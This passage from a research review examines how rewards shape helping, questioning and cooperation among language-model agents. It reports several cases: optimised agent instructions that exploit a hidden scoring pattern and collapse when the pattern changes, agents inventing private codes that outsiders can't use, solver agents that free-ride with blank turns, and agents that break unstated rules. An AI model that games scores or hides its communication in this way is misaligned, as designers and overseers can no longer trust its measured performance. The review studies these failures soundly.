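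Malenfant tested 67 combinations of fee and share and collected 3,015 decisions from each of five models. The prompt showed the payoffs and asked the agent to maximise its own. When questioned separately, the models identified the better-paid choice at least 99.7% of the time. The table shows how often they helped. "Just below" and "just above" mean that the share was 0.05 below or above the boundary.

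| Model | Just below | At the boundary | Just above | All cases where helping lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 68.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 46.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | 70.2% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.9% |

Malenfant estimated the share at which each of three models would help half the time. The estimates differed from the predicted boundary by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. At a fee of 0.10, where the prediction is 0.45, the estimates were 0.438, 0.474 and 0.421, respectively. These small errors mostly reflect what the models did when the two choices had equal payoffs. Sol usually helped in a tie and Nemotron almost never did, which moves their estimates in opposite directions.

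Opus switched close to the boundary, but it was more likely to help when helping lost it more reward. It helped in 46.3% of all cases where helping lost it reward, compared with 14.8% of those just below the boundary, where the loss was smallest. In its stated reasons, Opus often put the danger to its partner ahead of its own payoff, and it did so more often when the conflict was large.

Fable 5 helped in 1,366 of the 1,395 cases where helping lost it reward. It typically noted that the other choice earned more reward, then refused to accept an unsafe outcome for its partner in exchange. The wording may have influenced this, because the prompt describes the partner's bad option as "unsafe" and current models, including Anthropic's Fable, have had extensive safety training. By contrast, a missing sales figure at the company in Yadav and colleagues' study is not a safety risk. Repeating Malenfant's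 test with a neutral word such as "unavailable" would show how much of the helping depends on the word "unsafe".

Fable was also far less helpful than Sol in the full game, where another live agent replaced the script. With a fee of 0.10 and the team reward split equally, Fable looked up the danger 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded, while Sol looked it up every time and its teams always succeeded.

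The incentive in the full game is different, because the team needs both agents to help. Each gets 0.55 if both help and 0.35 if neither does. If only one helps, it gets −0.10 and its partner gets 0.50. An agent therefore benefits from helping only if it is at least 90% sure that its partner will help too. Doubt about the partner could explain Fable's reluctance, but an agent that consistently put the partner's safety first would have helped anyway. About half of Fable's replies also broke the required format. The 97.9% figure applies to one set-up and is a poor guide to how generous Fable is in general.

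### Team success without helping

Malenfant also studied what happens when a designer improves the agents' instructions by trial and error. An optimiser called GEPA shows a model the scores and partial records of earlier games, has it rewrite its own instructions, and keeps the versions that score well. The model's weights don't change. The score is the two agents' average earnings, so it rewards the pair's results.

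With Muse Spark 1.1, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while lookups fell from 51.1% of opportunities to 0.3%. The agents had found that in the standard version of the game, the option with the most points is always the unsafe one. The rules don't mention this, but it affects the scores across many games. All three sets of optimised instructions told the agents to avoid the option with the most points and choose the one with the next most.

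This was the better strategy under Malenfant's scoring. Two agents that help each other perfectly each earn 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55. Two agents that use the pattern can also answer their easy questions and avoid the fee, so each earns 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1. Optimising the joint score had removed the need for help, at least while the pattern held.

Malenfant then changed the pattern but kept the instructions the same. When the unsafe option no longer depended on the points, Muse's team success fell from 100% to 12.5%. When the option with the fewest points was always unsafe, team success fell to 0%. Muse with its original instructions succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time on these two versions, respectively, so the versions themselves weren't harder.

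Claude Opus 4.8 went through the same optimisation three times and reached 100% team success each time. One of the resulting sets of instructions had the agents look up the danger at every opportunity, and it kept working when the pattern changed. The other two relied on the pattern and failed just as Muse's had. A designer who saw only the original team-success scores could not have known which instructions relied on the pattern.

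### How CREDIT rewards a lookup

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, is designed to make the shortcut fail during optimisation. It creates versions of each practice game that look identical to the agents but hide the danger behind different options. With two agents there are four versions, and a fixed rule such as "avoid the option with the most points" can't succeed in all of them.

CREDIT then replays each version with and without the lookup. The value of the lookup is

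value = (score with the lookup) − (best score without it)

The agent receives credit only if it looks up the danger in all four versions. The credit is the smallest of the four values, or zero if that value is negative. The method also trains looking up, warning and heeding a warning separately before combining them, so that a mistake in one step doesn't make the others seem worthless.

With the instructions that CREDIT produced, Muse looked up the danger at every opportunity and its teams won every game, whichever pattern Malenfant used. Opus had the same results. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B looked up the danger 99.0% of the time under the original pattern, but its teams succeeded in only 42.2% of games because the agents often failed to pass on or use what they had learned.

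The credit formula probably explains little of Opus's success. Suppose one agent skips its lookup and answers its easy question. If its partner then chooses wrongly, the pair's average score is 0.20, and a lookup would have been worth 0.35. If the partner guesses correctly, the score is 0.775, and a lookup would have been worth −0.225. Because the smallest value is negative, the credit is zero. The credit was zero in all three Opus runs, and the instructions passed because they met the method's other requirements. An earlier stage gives a clearer reason to help because it compares the worst outcomes, which in this example are 0.55 with a lookup and 0.20 without. Opus had also been looking up the danger 90% of the time before any optimisation.

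CREDIT made helping reliable, but Opus didn't learn when help was unnecessary. When the unsafe option was always the one with the fewest points, an agent could avoid it without a lookup by choosing the option with the most. Opus still paid for a lookup every time, even though none improved the score.

### Describing a payoff and training on it

Papangelis and colleagues changed their restaurant agents' weights by rewarding each agent for its own payoff, but neither of these studies did so. Yadav and colleagues only described the payoffs. Malenfant retrained some smaller models, but used either examples of the complete helping sequence or a reward for matching a chosen act. The results therefore show how finished models respond to a situation, and earlier training could have produced both o3's bargaining and Fable's generosity.

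Other evidence suggests that models have strong tendencies in such games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* compared models with people in 2026. In the prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in roughly 20% to 50% of cases, while every model either cooperated much more often or never cooperated.

Malenfant came closest to comparing own and joint rewards in a set of tests that again rewrote the agents' instructions. GEPA optimised the instructions for OLMo-7B in several classic games, first for the agent's own payoff and then for the group's. In the stag hunt, where each player does best if both cooperate, the agents coordinated 97.7% of the time with the own-payoff objective and 100% with the group objective. In a trust game, the figures for the cooperative policy were 25.0% and 100%, but the own-payoff figure varied widely between runs.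 The group objective also left total welfare in the trust game lower than before optimisation, so that result is difficult to interpret.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence because it used reinforcement learning to change the models themselves. The models began with cooperative habits, but after standard training in games where individual and group interests conflict, they became opportunistic and could exploit even advanced models. A different training method, which accounts for how the other agent learns, led to higher joint payoffs. The result for standard training agrees with earlier work on small networks, which *CoopEval* (2026) also cites as a reason to expect independent learners to stop cooperating in one-off dilemmas.

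A model that helps at its own expense when it reads about a payoff may therefore stop once training rewards it for that payoff alone. The effect of training is less clear in Yadav and colleagues' company, where sharing neither raises nor lowers the sender's revenue. Training on Rᵢ would give an agent no direct reason to change its habits, so o3 might go on bargaining and Gemini-2.5-Pro might go on sharing. If agents learned to withhold information from colleagues who had refused them, sharing would begin to raise the sender's revenue, and even o3 might learn to share.

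## Do assistants trained on people's ratings ask too few questions?

Most people use language models as assistants, in conversations where only one of the two parties has been trained. The user's request may be incomplete, and the assistant either answers it or asks what the user meant. The assistant is trained partly on ratings of single replies. If raters undervalue questions, that training could make the assistant behave like the restaurant provider that made an offer without asking for the area.

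### How a single rating treats a question

Preference training starts with a model that can already write passable replies. The model produces two or more candidates for the next turn of a conversation, and a rater picks the better one. In the older method, a second model learns to predict such choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant to earn high predicted ratings. A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the second model and adjusts the assistant to maximise

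log σ(β · [m(preferred) − m(rejected)]), where m(r) = log(π(r) / π₀(r))

Here π(r) is the probability the assistant now gives to reply r, and π₀(r) is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling constant. Training makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. Both methods learn only from which reply the rater picked.

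Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that assistants often guess what a user means because raters judge each reply before the conversation continues. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people ask who won the football championship, and 60 mean soccer while 40 mean American football. An answer about soccer satisfies 60 people immediately, while the question "Which kind of football?" satisfies nobody yet, so a rater who meant soccer will probably prefer the answer. If the developer goes by the majority of raters, training makes the assistant less likely to ask. But asking was the better choice if 90 of the 100 would have got the right answer after replying to the question.

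Raters have other habits that may discourage assistants from asking questions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers look more helpful and that raters sometimes prefer a fluent but wrong answer.

As with the provider, a question helps through what the other party does next, and the score leaves out that benefit. But here the score is a person's opinion, so it is "subjective" in the way that questionnaire scores are. A rater who wants the user to get the right answer might well reward the question after seeing where it led. The provider's measure would have counted against its question even when applied to the whole conversation.

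The user also isn't being trained, so unlike the seeker in the 2019 side experiment, a user who gets the wrong answer still wants the right one and can say so. Asking too few questions should therefore do less harm here, as long as the user notices the mistake.

### What preference training did to questions

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured how often models check or signal understanding. They took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation. For each of that person's turns, a model wrote its own reply based on the conversation up to that point. GPT-4 then labelled the replies that contained a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement such as "I see".

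On average, ChatGPT 3.5's replies were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these acts. But the gap varied a lot, and in the English lessons the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers did (11.6% of turns, compared with 12.0% for teachers). The table shows the emotional-support conversations, where Shaikh and colleagues also looked for causes.

| Who wrote the replies | Follow-up questions | Clarifying questions |
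|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 3.1% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B before preference training | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Mistral 7B after preference training | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| ChatGPT 3.5 with instructions to ask | 42.3% | 1.2% |

They trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example replies and then with DPO. The first stage had no clear effect. During the second, the places where the model used these acts matched the places where people had used them less and less. This finding concerns timing more than frequency. Follow-up questions became somewhat rarer. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, but they were so rare throughout that the change means little.

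In the training data, questions appeared in 13.8% of preferred replies and 18.4% of rejected ones, which fits the suspicion about raters. However, the dataset was synthetic, so the difference isn't direct evidence about human raters. Shaikh and colleagues also examined Llama models trained on real human feedback. In those models, the three kinds of act became 7.0% rarer with one training method and 12.1% rarer with DPO. That supports the account, but a drop of this size would explain only a small part of a 77.5% gap.

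Telling ChatGPT 3.5 to ask questions made it ask more follow-up questions than people did, but its clarifying questions still matched people's no better than chance.

### Letting the rater see what the question leads to

If the problem is that raters judge too early, letting them see more of the conversation should help. Zhang and colleagues proposed that raters answer the model's question and read its next reply before judging. They simulated this with factual questions to which several annotators had given different answers, treating each answer as what one user wanted. A clarifying question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted after replying to it, and a direct answer's score was the share of users who wanted that answer. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions.

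The table gives F1 scores, as percentages, for how well each system's answers matched the ones the users expected.

| System | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, also trained on single-turn ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, also trained on the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

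Judging questions by the later answers worked best with all three models. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single-turn ratings came from an existing reward model trained on general conversations, while the later-answer method also used the correct answers for this task. In the last two rows, training only ranked questions against other questions, so it could teach a model what to ask but not whether to ask.

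Zhang and colleagues trained other models to choose between asking and answering, with less success. Their Llama 2 model asked 56% of the time and scored 24.3, while asking equally often but at random scored 23.4. Its choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, against 52.1% for random choices. It beat random choice by a wider margin at answering directly when the question was clear and its answer was right (61.9% against 55.4%). Looking one exchange ahead improved the questions far more than it improved the decision to ask one.

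Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, looked further ahead. For each possible reply, they had a language model play the user and continue the conversation for a few turns. The reply's reward was the average, over these simulated futures, of

R = task success − length penalty + interactivity

where another language model rated the interactivity. In one example, the user wants code to split a text file into words. One reply supplies the code at once but makes several unrequested choices, such as removing common words. The other asks about such choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the code. Scoring the two replies on task success alone gave both zero, since the code was wrong and the question contained none. The simulated futures clearly favoured the question.

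Simulating future turns seems to have mattered, although the interactivity rating could have encouraged questions for their own sake. When Wu and colleagues trained on the same three ingredients without this simulation, the model did worse at helping with documents.

Wu and colleagues then had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants: Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or CollabLLM. They report 17.6% higher satisfaction with CollabLLM. Its users finished 10.4% faster than those with the plain model and 15.6% faster than those with the instructed model, which one participant said had asked "the same questions over and over". Asking questions can therefore save time, but a blanket instruction to ask made users slower than those with the plain model.

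### How often newer models ask

The models in those experiments are small or old. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten somewhat later ones, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 factual questions. Most could label 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous, but many also gave clear questions that label, so the figure overstates how well they detect ambiguity. When they had to answer the questions, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards the models for hiding the ambiguity they can detect.

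A wrong guess can do more damage in a long task, and some agents that carry out such tasks ask much more. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three models office tasks with information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. They call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier, which seems harsh because every task had something missing, though some of the gaps were harmless. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks, found a similar difference. Among trials in which an agent asked anything, a language-model judge found excessive questions in 38% of GPT-5.2's and too little clarification in 31% of the Gemini models'. Preference training may affect how often models ask, but it hasn't made these models ask at similar rates.

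The agents also asked late. In the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Sonnet 50%. In a separate test on tool-using tasks, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information themselves at different points. Agents that weren't given the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. Learning it a tenth of the way through raised this to 78%, but learning it halfway through raised it only to 44%.

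The most recent figures come from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 tasks. Each task had one complete version and six with something vague or missing. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the value of answers by replacing the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete version.

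When the goal was missing, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%. Since agents succeeded 76.5% of the time with complete instructions, this implies that they asked in roughly a third of the runs. When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits, the estimate rose only from 0% to 3.2%, which implies that agents asked in about one run in twenty-five. They finished the task in 77.5% of the runs with a missing restriction, and broke the unstated rule every time they did. An agent may have no sign that a rule is missing, though it can tell when it has no goal.

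The rate also depended on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and context. The same five models asked questions in 26.6% of incomplete tasks with one harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. So a low rate in a finished product is weak evidence about how raters treated questions during training.

### When a question isn't worth asking

Every question takes some of the user's time, and *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that an assistant has to weigh that time against the improvement the user's answer makes possible.

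*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026) tells a shopping agent that a question uses up some of the shopper's patience and a refused purchase uses up twice as much. If the agent's best guess is right with probability p, and either an answer or a refusal would settle what the shopper wants, then asking uses up 1 unit of patience and guessing uses up 2(1 − p) on average. The agent should therefore ask only if p is below one half. If a mistake is ten times as bad as a question, as it might be with an order that can't be returned, the agent should ask unless it is more than 90% sure.

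An agent should not ask a question when it can find the answer itself. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its agent not to ask for anything its tools can retrieve. Similarly, a restaurant provider should not ask the seeker which restaurants are cheap.

Training that encourages clarifying questions can also encourage needless ones. On a set of questions about short passages, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If half of users' questions are ambiguous, CollabLLM would ask about 18 more useful clarifying questions and 9 more needless ones per hundred user questions, but if only a tenth are ambiguous, it would ask about 4 more useful ones and 16 more needless ones.

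You can't tell whether an assistant asks too few questions just from how many it asks. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that training methods with similar asking rates on vague instructions can differ substantially in how well they tell vague instructions from complete ones. Its own method asked questions on 85.6% of the vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask on 84.0% of all instructions, so a model can learn to ask often when instructions are vague and still tell them from complete ones.

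### Models as partners in a group

Two studies examine whether ordinary preference training suits a model to working with several partners. In *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025), a trained adviser joins a group solving a puzzle and is meant to prompt the others to reconsider their assumptions without supplying the answer. In one puzzle, the group sees four cards and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The right choice is the vowel and the odd number.

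They object that standard training treats an adviser's remark as if it had its intended effect, when partners may misread or ignore it. For example, if the adviser suggests turning over the odd number, the group may turn over the even one as well. Their alternative, FAAF, trains the adviser to respond to the specific disagreement in the group. They tested each adviser in 50 simulated conversations, and again with group members instructed to acknowledge its remarks but not act on them.

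| Adviser's training | Correct solutions | Correct when the group resists |
|---|---|---|
| Copying good examples | 35.5% | 28.3% |
| Reinforcement learning from a reward model | 40.9% | 38.2% |
| DPO | 41.8% | 42.8% |
| FAAF | 48.5% | 52.6% |

FAAF did best, but both ordinary preference methods beat copying examples, so these results don't show that preference training damages collaboration. In a second puzzle, groups worked out the weights of some blocks. Groups with the DPO adviser agreed on more statements than groups with the FAAF adviser (5.7 against 5.1), but a larger share of the statements they agreed on was wrong (16.6% against 7.1%).

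In this study, GPT-4o played the group and scored each remark by its effect on the group's progress, so the ratings didn't come from people judging isolated replies. Language models also played the partners in the tests.

Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, trained the group members instead and kept the adviser fixed. A good member has to use sound advice and resist bad advice. Their method, ICR, adds a penalty to the usual reward. The penalty grows with how much the probability of the member's reply would change if the prompt said that the adviser's suggestion could not help. Members trained this way scored 0.88 out of 1 on the card puzzle, against 0.82 with DPO and 0.71 with copying. On the blocks, they scored 14.1 on a measure that combines agreement and correctness, against 9.6 with DPO.

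Nath and Krishnaswamy also prove that when a partner's advice matters, standard training generally falls short of the best policy unless the reward already captures the advice's influence. The shortfall therefore comes from what the reward leaves out rather than from reward-based learning in general. ICR uses ordinary reinforcement learning but modifies the reward with a penalty. A penalty weight of 0.2 worked best in their tests, while a weight of 1 made the members so consistent that they did worse at the puzzle.

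## Does giving every agent the same reward solve the problem?

If a designer gives both agents the joint score, each agent's reward includes its partner's success. In the worked example, the provider lost 3 points by asking about the area, and the seeker lost 1 by repeating "north". Under a shared reward, the provider would gain 10.3 points and the seeker 15 for the same acts.

In the general rule, a shared reward makes the private gain from helping, Δq · V, equal to the joint gain, Δp · V, so an act benefits the agent exactly when it benefits the pair. Neither agent can gain at the other's expense, because both receive the same reward.

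Liu and Lane (2017), in *Iterative Policy Learning in End-to-End Trainable Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, trained an early restaurant system this way, using the same DSTC2 dialogues that Papangelis and colleagues used later. After every turn, the program compares the seeker's true goal with the provider's current estimate of it, and gives both agents the improvement:

rₖ = scoreₖ − scoreₖ₋₁

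Both agents therefore get a reward as soon as the answer to a question about the area brings the estimate closer to the goal. Without the discount on later rewards, the improvements would add up to the change in the score over the whole dialogue. The agents still work towards the same outcome but get the reward sooner.

The agents first copied recorded dialogues and succeeded 35.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning for the provider alone raised this to 50.2% or 50.6%, depending on the algorithm. Training both agents raised it to 61.1% or 64.7%. Liu and Lane updated one agent for 100 dialogues while holding the other fixed, then switched, to keep each agent's partner from changing too quickly.

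These figures measure the pair's joint performance, which could improve because the seeker became easier to understand or because the provider became better at understanding. Liu and Lane tested the agents only with each other, so the figures can't separate these two effects. They also didn't train a pair on role rewards, so the results show that a shared reward can work in this task, but not how much better it works than them.

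### Settling on a poor convention

When both agents get the same reward, the pair of policies that earns the highest reward is stable, because neither agent can raise that reward by changing its policy alone. But worse pairs can also be stable, and learning may stop at one of them.

Arkhangorodsky, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Approaches to Building Collaborative, Task-Oriented Dialog Agents through Self-Play*, studied this in a dialogue of two moves. The program randomly picks which of two cafés, Starbucks or Peet's, the passenger wants to go to. The passenger names a café, and the driver goes to one. Both agents get 1.1 if the passenger names the right café and the driver goes there, 1.0 if the passenger names the wrong café but the driver goes to the right one, and −1 if the driver goes to the wrong one.

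The game tree starts with the random choice of destination, branches on what the passenger says and then on where the driver goes, and ends in eight outcomes. The driver has four decision points but can't tell all of them apart. When the driver hears "Starbucks", the passenger may want Starbucks or may be naming the wrong café, and the driver has to use the same rule in both cases. In game theory, an information set is a group of decision points that a player can't tell apart. The driver has two, one for each café name it might hear.

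The table shows what both agents receive if each follows a consistent habit.

| | Driver goes to the café it hears | Driver goes to the other café |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger names the café it wants | 1.1 | −1 |
| Passenger names the other café | −1 | 1.0 |

Arkhangorodsky and colleagues call the bottom right-hand cell "opposite day". Both agents would drop from 1.0 to −1 if only the passenger started naming the café it wanted, or if only the driver started going to the café it heard. Both would be better off in the top left-hand cell, but they would have to change together to get there.

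An equilibrium is a pair of policies that neither agent can improve alone, and this small game has seven. In one of the worst, the passenger always says "Starbucks" and the driver always goes there. They are right half the time and average 0.05. Neither can do better alone, because the passenger's word carries no information and the driver ignores it. Apart from honesty and opposite day, every equilibrium averages 0.05 or less.

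In practice, the agents avoided the worst outcomes. Arkhangorodsky and colleagues trained them with two algorithms, each from 100 random starting points and for 27,000 dialogues per run. The pair reached the best reward in 97 runs with a simple policy-gradient method and in 84 with PPO, a more elaborate method that limits how far the policy moves at each step. All the other runs ended in opposite day.

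They could also avoid opposite day by calculating every equilibrium and choosing the best, which took less than a second. That is practical for a tree with eight endings, but in the restaurant task, where each agent has 23 acts, there are 529 ways for each agent to take one turn and nearly 280,000 ways for each to take two.

Opposite day is only 0.1 points worse than honesty, but a poor convention in the restaurant task could be much more harmful. Suppose the seeker in the worked example hasn't learned to answer questions. If the provider asks about the area, it wastes a turn and lowers the joint score from 6.7 to 5.7. The provider learns not to ask, so the seeker gets no practice at answering. Each agent is doing the best it can given the other's behaviour, but the pair scores 6.7 when it could score 17. The kitchen agents had a similar difficulty and never delivered any soup when their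 only reward was a shared one for delivering it.

### A code that outsiders can't use

A person who got into the opposite-day car and asked for Starbucks would end up at Peet's. Arkhangorodsky and colleagues included the extra 0.1 for naming the right café to discourage such private codes. Without it, agents that swapped the names would earn the same reward as agents people could understand.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) examines the codes that agents invent when they start with no language. An answerer sees one of 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. A questioner can't see the object but knows which two of its attributes it has to report, such as its colour and then its shape. The two exchange symbols over two rounds, with the questioner going first, and then the questioner guesses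 the attributes. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the questioner gets both right and −10 otherwise.

The symbols mean nothing at the start. Kottur and colleagues trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, under three different limits on communication.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | Right on training objects | Right on new objects | At least one attribute right on new objects |
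|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It gave every object its own pairs of symbols, and the questioner learned which object each pair stood for. The agents earned the full reward in training but failed on new objects, which had no assigned pairs. The questions had become useless even though both agents had the same reward. Malenfant's optimised agents also reached perfect team scores without looking anything up.

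The second setting had too few symbols for that. The questioner used its first symbol to indicate which two attributes it needed, and its second had no consistent meaning. The answerer combined its two symbols into a code for a pair of attributes, so the same symbol could mean different things in different rounds and tasks.

Kottur and colleagues then removed the answerer's memory. It could no longer tell the first round from the second, so a symbol had to mean the same thing in both. The questioner now used one symbol to ask for shape, one for colour and one for style, and the answerer used consistent symbols for the values. Most of the remaining errors happened when the questioner asked correctly and the answerer gave the wrong value for an object it hadn't seen.

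The test was small. It held out a fifth of the objects, about 13, and with six possible tasks that makes 78 questions. The three pairs answered 20, 30 and 58 of them correctly. But these differences are large, and the reward was the same in all three settings, so the limits on communication made the code easier to understand.

Designers of dialogue agents have found other ways to limit private codes. Papangelis and colleagues made their agents communicate through language models trained on human dialogues, which left less room for invented meanings. Liu and Lane sampled the seeker's acts at random from its policy, even during tests, partly to keep the two agents from "fully cooperating with each other and exploiting the game". Current language models start with a human language, so they don't need to invent one, although training can still change how they use it.

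### When the reward doesn't show who helped

A shared reward reflects how well the team did but doesn't show which actions made the difference. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys methods for training teams of language models and lists two main risks of rewarding only the shared outcome. The learning signal may be spread too thinly over a long series of decisions, and an agent may free-ride, contributing almost nothing but getting the same credit as the rest.

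Zhang gives the example of a critic who rescues a 1,500-step task by pointing out that a plan won't work. If every message gets equal credit, training reinforces that warning no more than the routine messages around it.

The difficulty depends on how much one act changes the outcome. If an act raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, it takes roughly 800 attempts with the act and 800 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. The provider's question in the worked example raises the chance from 33% to 90%, so about four attempts of each kind would be enough. A shared reward may be enough to identify the helpful acts quite quickly in a short dialogue between two agents, but each agent's contribution may be hard to detect in a large team working for hours.

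Free-riding here has a different cause than in Holmström's teams, where a member who slacks off bears only part of the loss. An agent that receives the whole joint score bears the whole loss, so it has no incentive to slack off. If it contributes nothing, that is more likely because it hasn't learned in training that contributing raises the score.

An error in the training method can also produce a lazy agent. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a system called ReMA, in which a planner and a solver take turns on a mathematics problem. One language model plays both roles with different instructions, so the solver can't gain anything at the planner's expense. Every turn gets credit for the final answer.

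After training, the solver often left its turns blank or repeated what the planner had written. To measure each role's influence, the researchers hid one turn at a time from the model and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Both roles had substantial influence before training, but afterwards the solver had much less than the planner.

Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems went from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after, a difference of only three problems, so the loss of influence is clearer than any loss of accuracy. Instructions against trivial replies brought accuracy to 75.6%. The researchers' full remedy, which includes crediting turns for their influence on later ones, brought it to 78.4%.

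Part of the cause was a formula meant to keep long conversations from dominating the training. It divides each turn's effect on the model by the number of turns, T:

effect of turn t = Zₜ / T

where Zₜ is the effect the turn would otherwise have. If two conversations reach the same correct answer, one in two turns and the other in four, each turn of the shorter one gets a weight of 1/2 and each turn of the longer one 1/4. Training therefore favours the shorter conversation, and conversations with blank or copied turns tended to be shorter. (For wrong answers, the division should discourage short conversations more strongly, although the researchers argue the reverse.) Removing it reduced the laziness but didn't end it.

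Some developers avoid the problem by training only the agent that assigns the work. Moonshot did this for its Kimi K2.5 model, which can direct up to 100 other agents. Others estimate each agent's contribution, for example by asking what the outcome would have been without that agent.

### Nine agents and one collective reward

Zarov, Course and colleagues at the company General Reasoning tried the simpler approach on a large scale in *Avalon-M1* (November 2026). They trained groups of up to nine language-model agents without estimating each agent's contribution. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a tester. All of them run on the same 120-billion-parameter model and differ only in their instructions and in what they have seen so far. They share files and communicate through a message board and direct messages.

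The group's reward is the sum of everything its agents earn from the task:

R = Σₖ Σₜ rₖ,ₜ

where rₖ,ₜ is what agent k earns at step t. For most tasks, the program makes 16 attempts and compares each attempt's R with the average. If an attempt did better than average, training makes everything that every agent wrote in it more likely, including the idle remarks. If it did worse, training makes all of it less likely.

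Giving every agent the same reward can work because idle remarks appear in both good and bad attempts, so their effects tend to cancel out, while helpful messages appear more often in good attempts. The effects only cancel out over a great many attempts. Training began with 200 groups of 16, or 3,200 attempts per step, and later steps used up to 900 groups. Zarov and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method alone would work for hundreds of agents.

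The reward wasn't purely collective, because faulty tool calls incurred small penalties on the turns that contained them. A group also lost points if it hired fewer specialists than it was allowed, so the hiring itself isn't evidence that the agents had learned the value of teamwork.

Even with a shared reward, an agent has no reason to send a message unless the message raises the score. Zarov and colleagues found that a single agent scored about as well as a group with eight specialists when both wrote the same total amount of text. The group's main advantage was that it took only about a third of the time. A reward based only on the final score doesn't count speed, so the researchers set a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training. A message that helped the group get more done before the limit could then raise its score. In a typical training step, 35% to 50%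 of attempts ran until time was up.

Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks that the agents hadn't trained on rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, with gains on 12 of them. That average covers groups of two, four and eight specialists as well as a single agent working alone, so not all of the gain comes from better teamwork. After training, a group of eight specialists beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and by an average of 3.6 points across all 16. The group did much better at advanced mathematical proofs (39.0% against 23.8%) but worse on a test of command-line work (41.6% against 48.3%).

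So the agents learned useful teamwork without individual credit, which counters the claim that a single reward is too weak a signal to train language-model teams. Individual credit might still have helped them learn faster or better, but Zarov and colleagues didn't train a comparable group with it. They also didn't train a single agent with the same amount of computing.

### Offers of help, and cooperation in other games

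The reward gave each agent credit for its colleagues' progress, so Zarov et al. looked for signs of helpfulness. Early in training, a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague in about 10% of the attempts that involved at least two specialists. By the end, this rose to nearly 60%. In one late example, a specialist working on football bets found no model in the shared files, then asked the colleague building it how the work was going and offered to help.

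The attempts also became longer, from 1.3 to 2.5 hours on average, which gave the agents more time to make an offer. But at the same hourly rate, the longer attempts would have raised the figure only from 10% to about 18%. Most of the increase must have other causes, which could include larger teams, different tasks or a greater willingness to help.

The agents also spent more effort checking one another's work, which, unlike an offer, is clearly help. The share of groups with at least one review rose from 40% to 67%, and the amount of text the agents wrote and read for reviews rose from about 900 to 2,900 tokens (words or parts of words) per hour of group activity.

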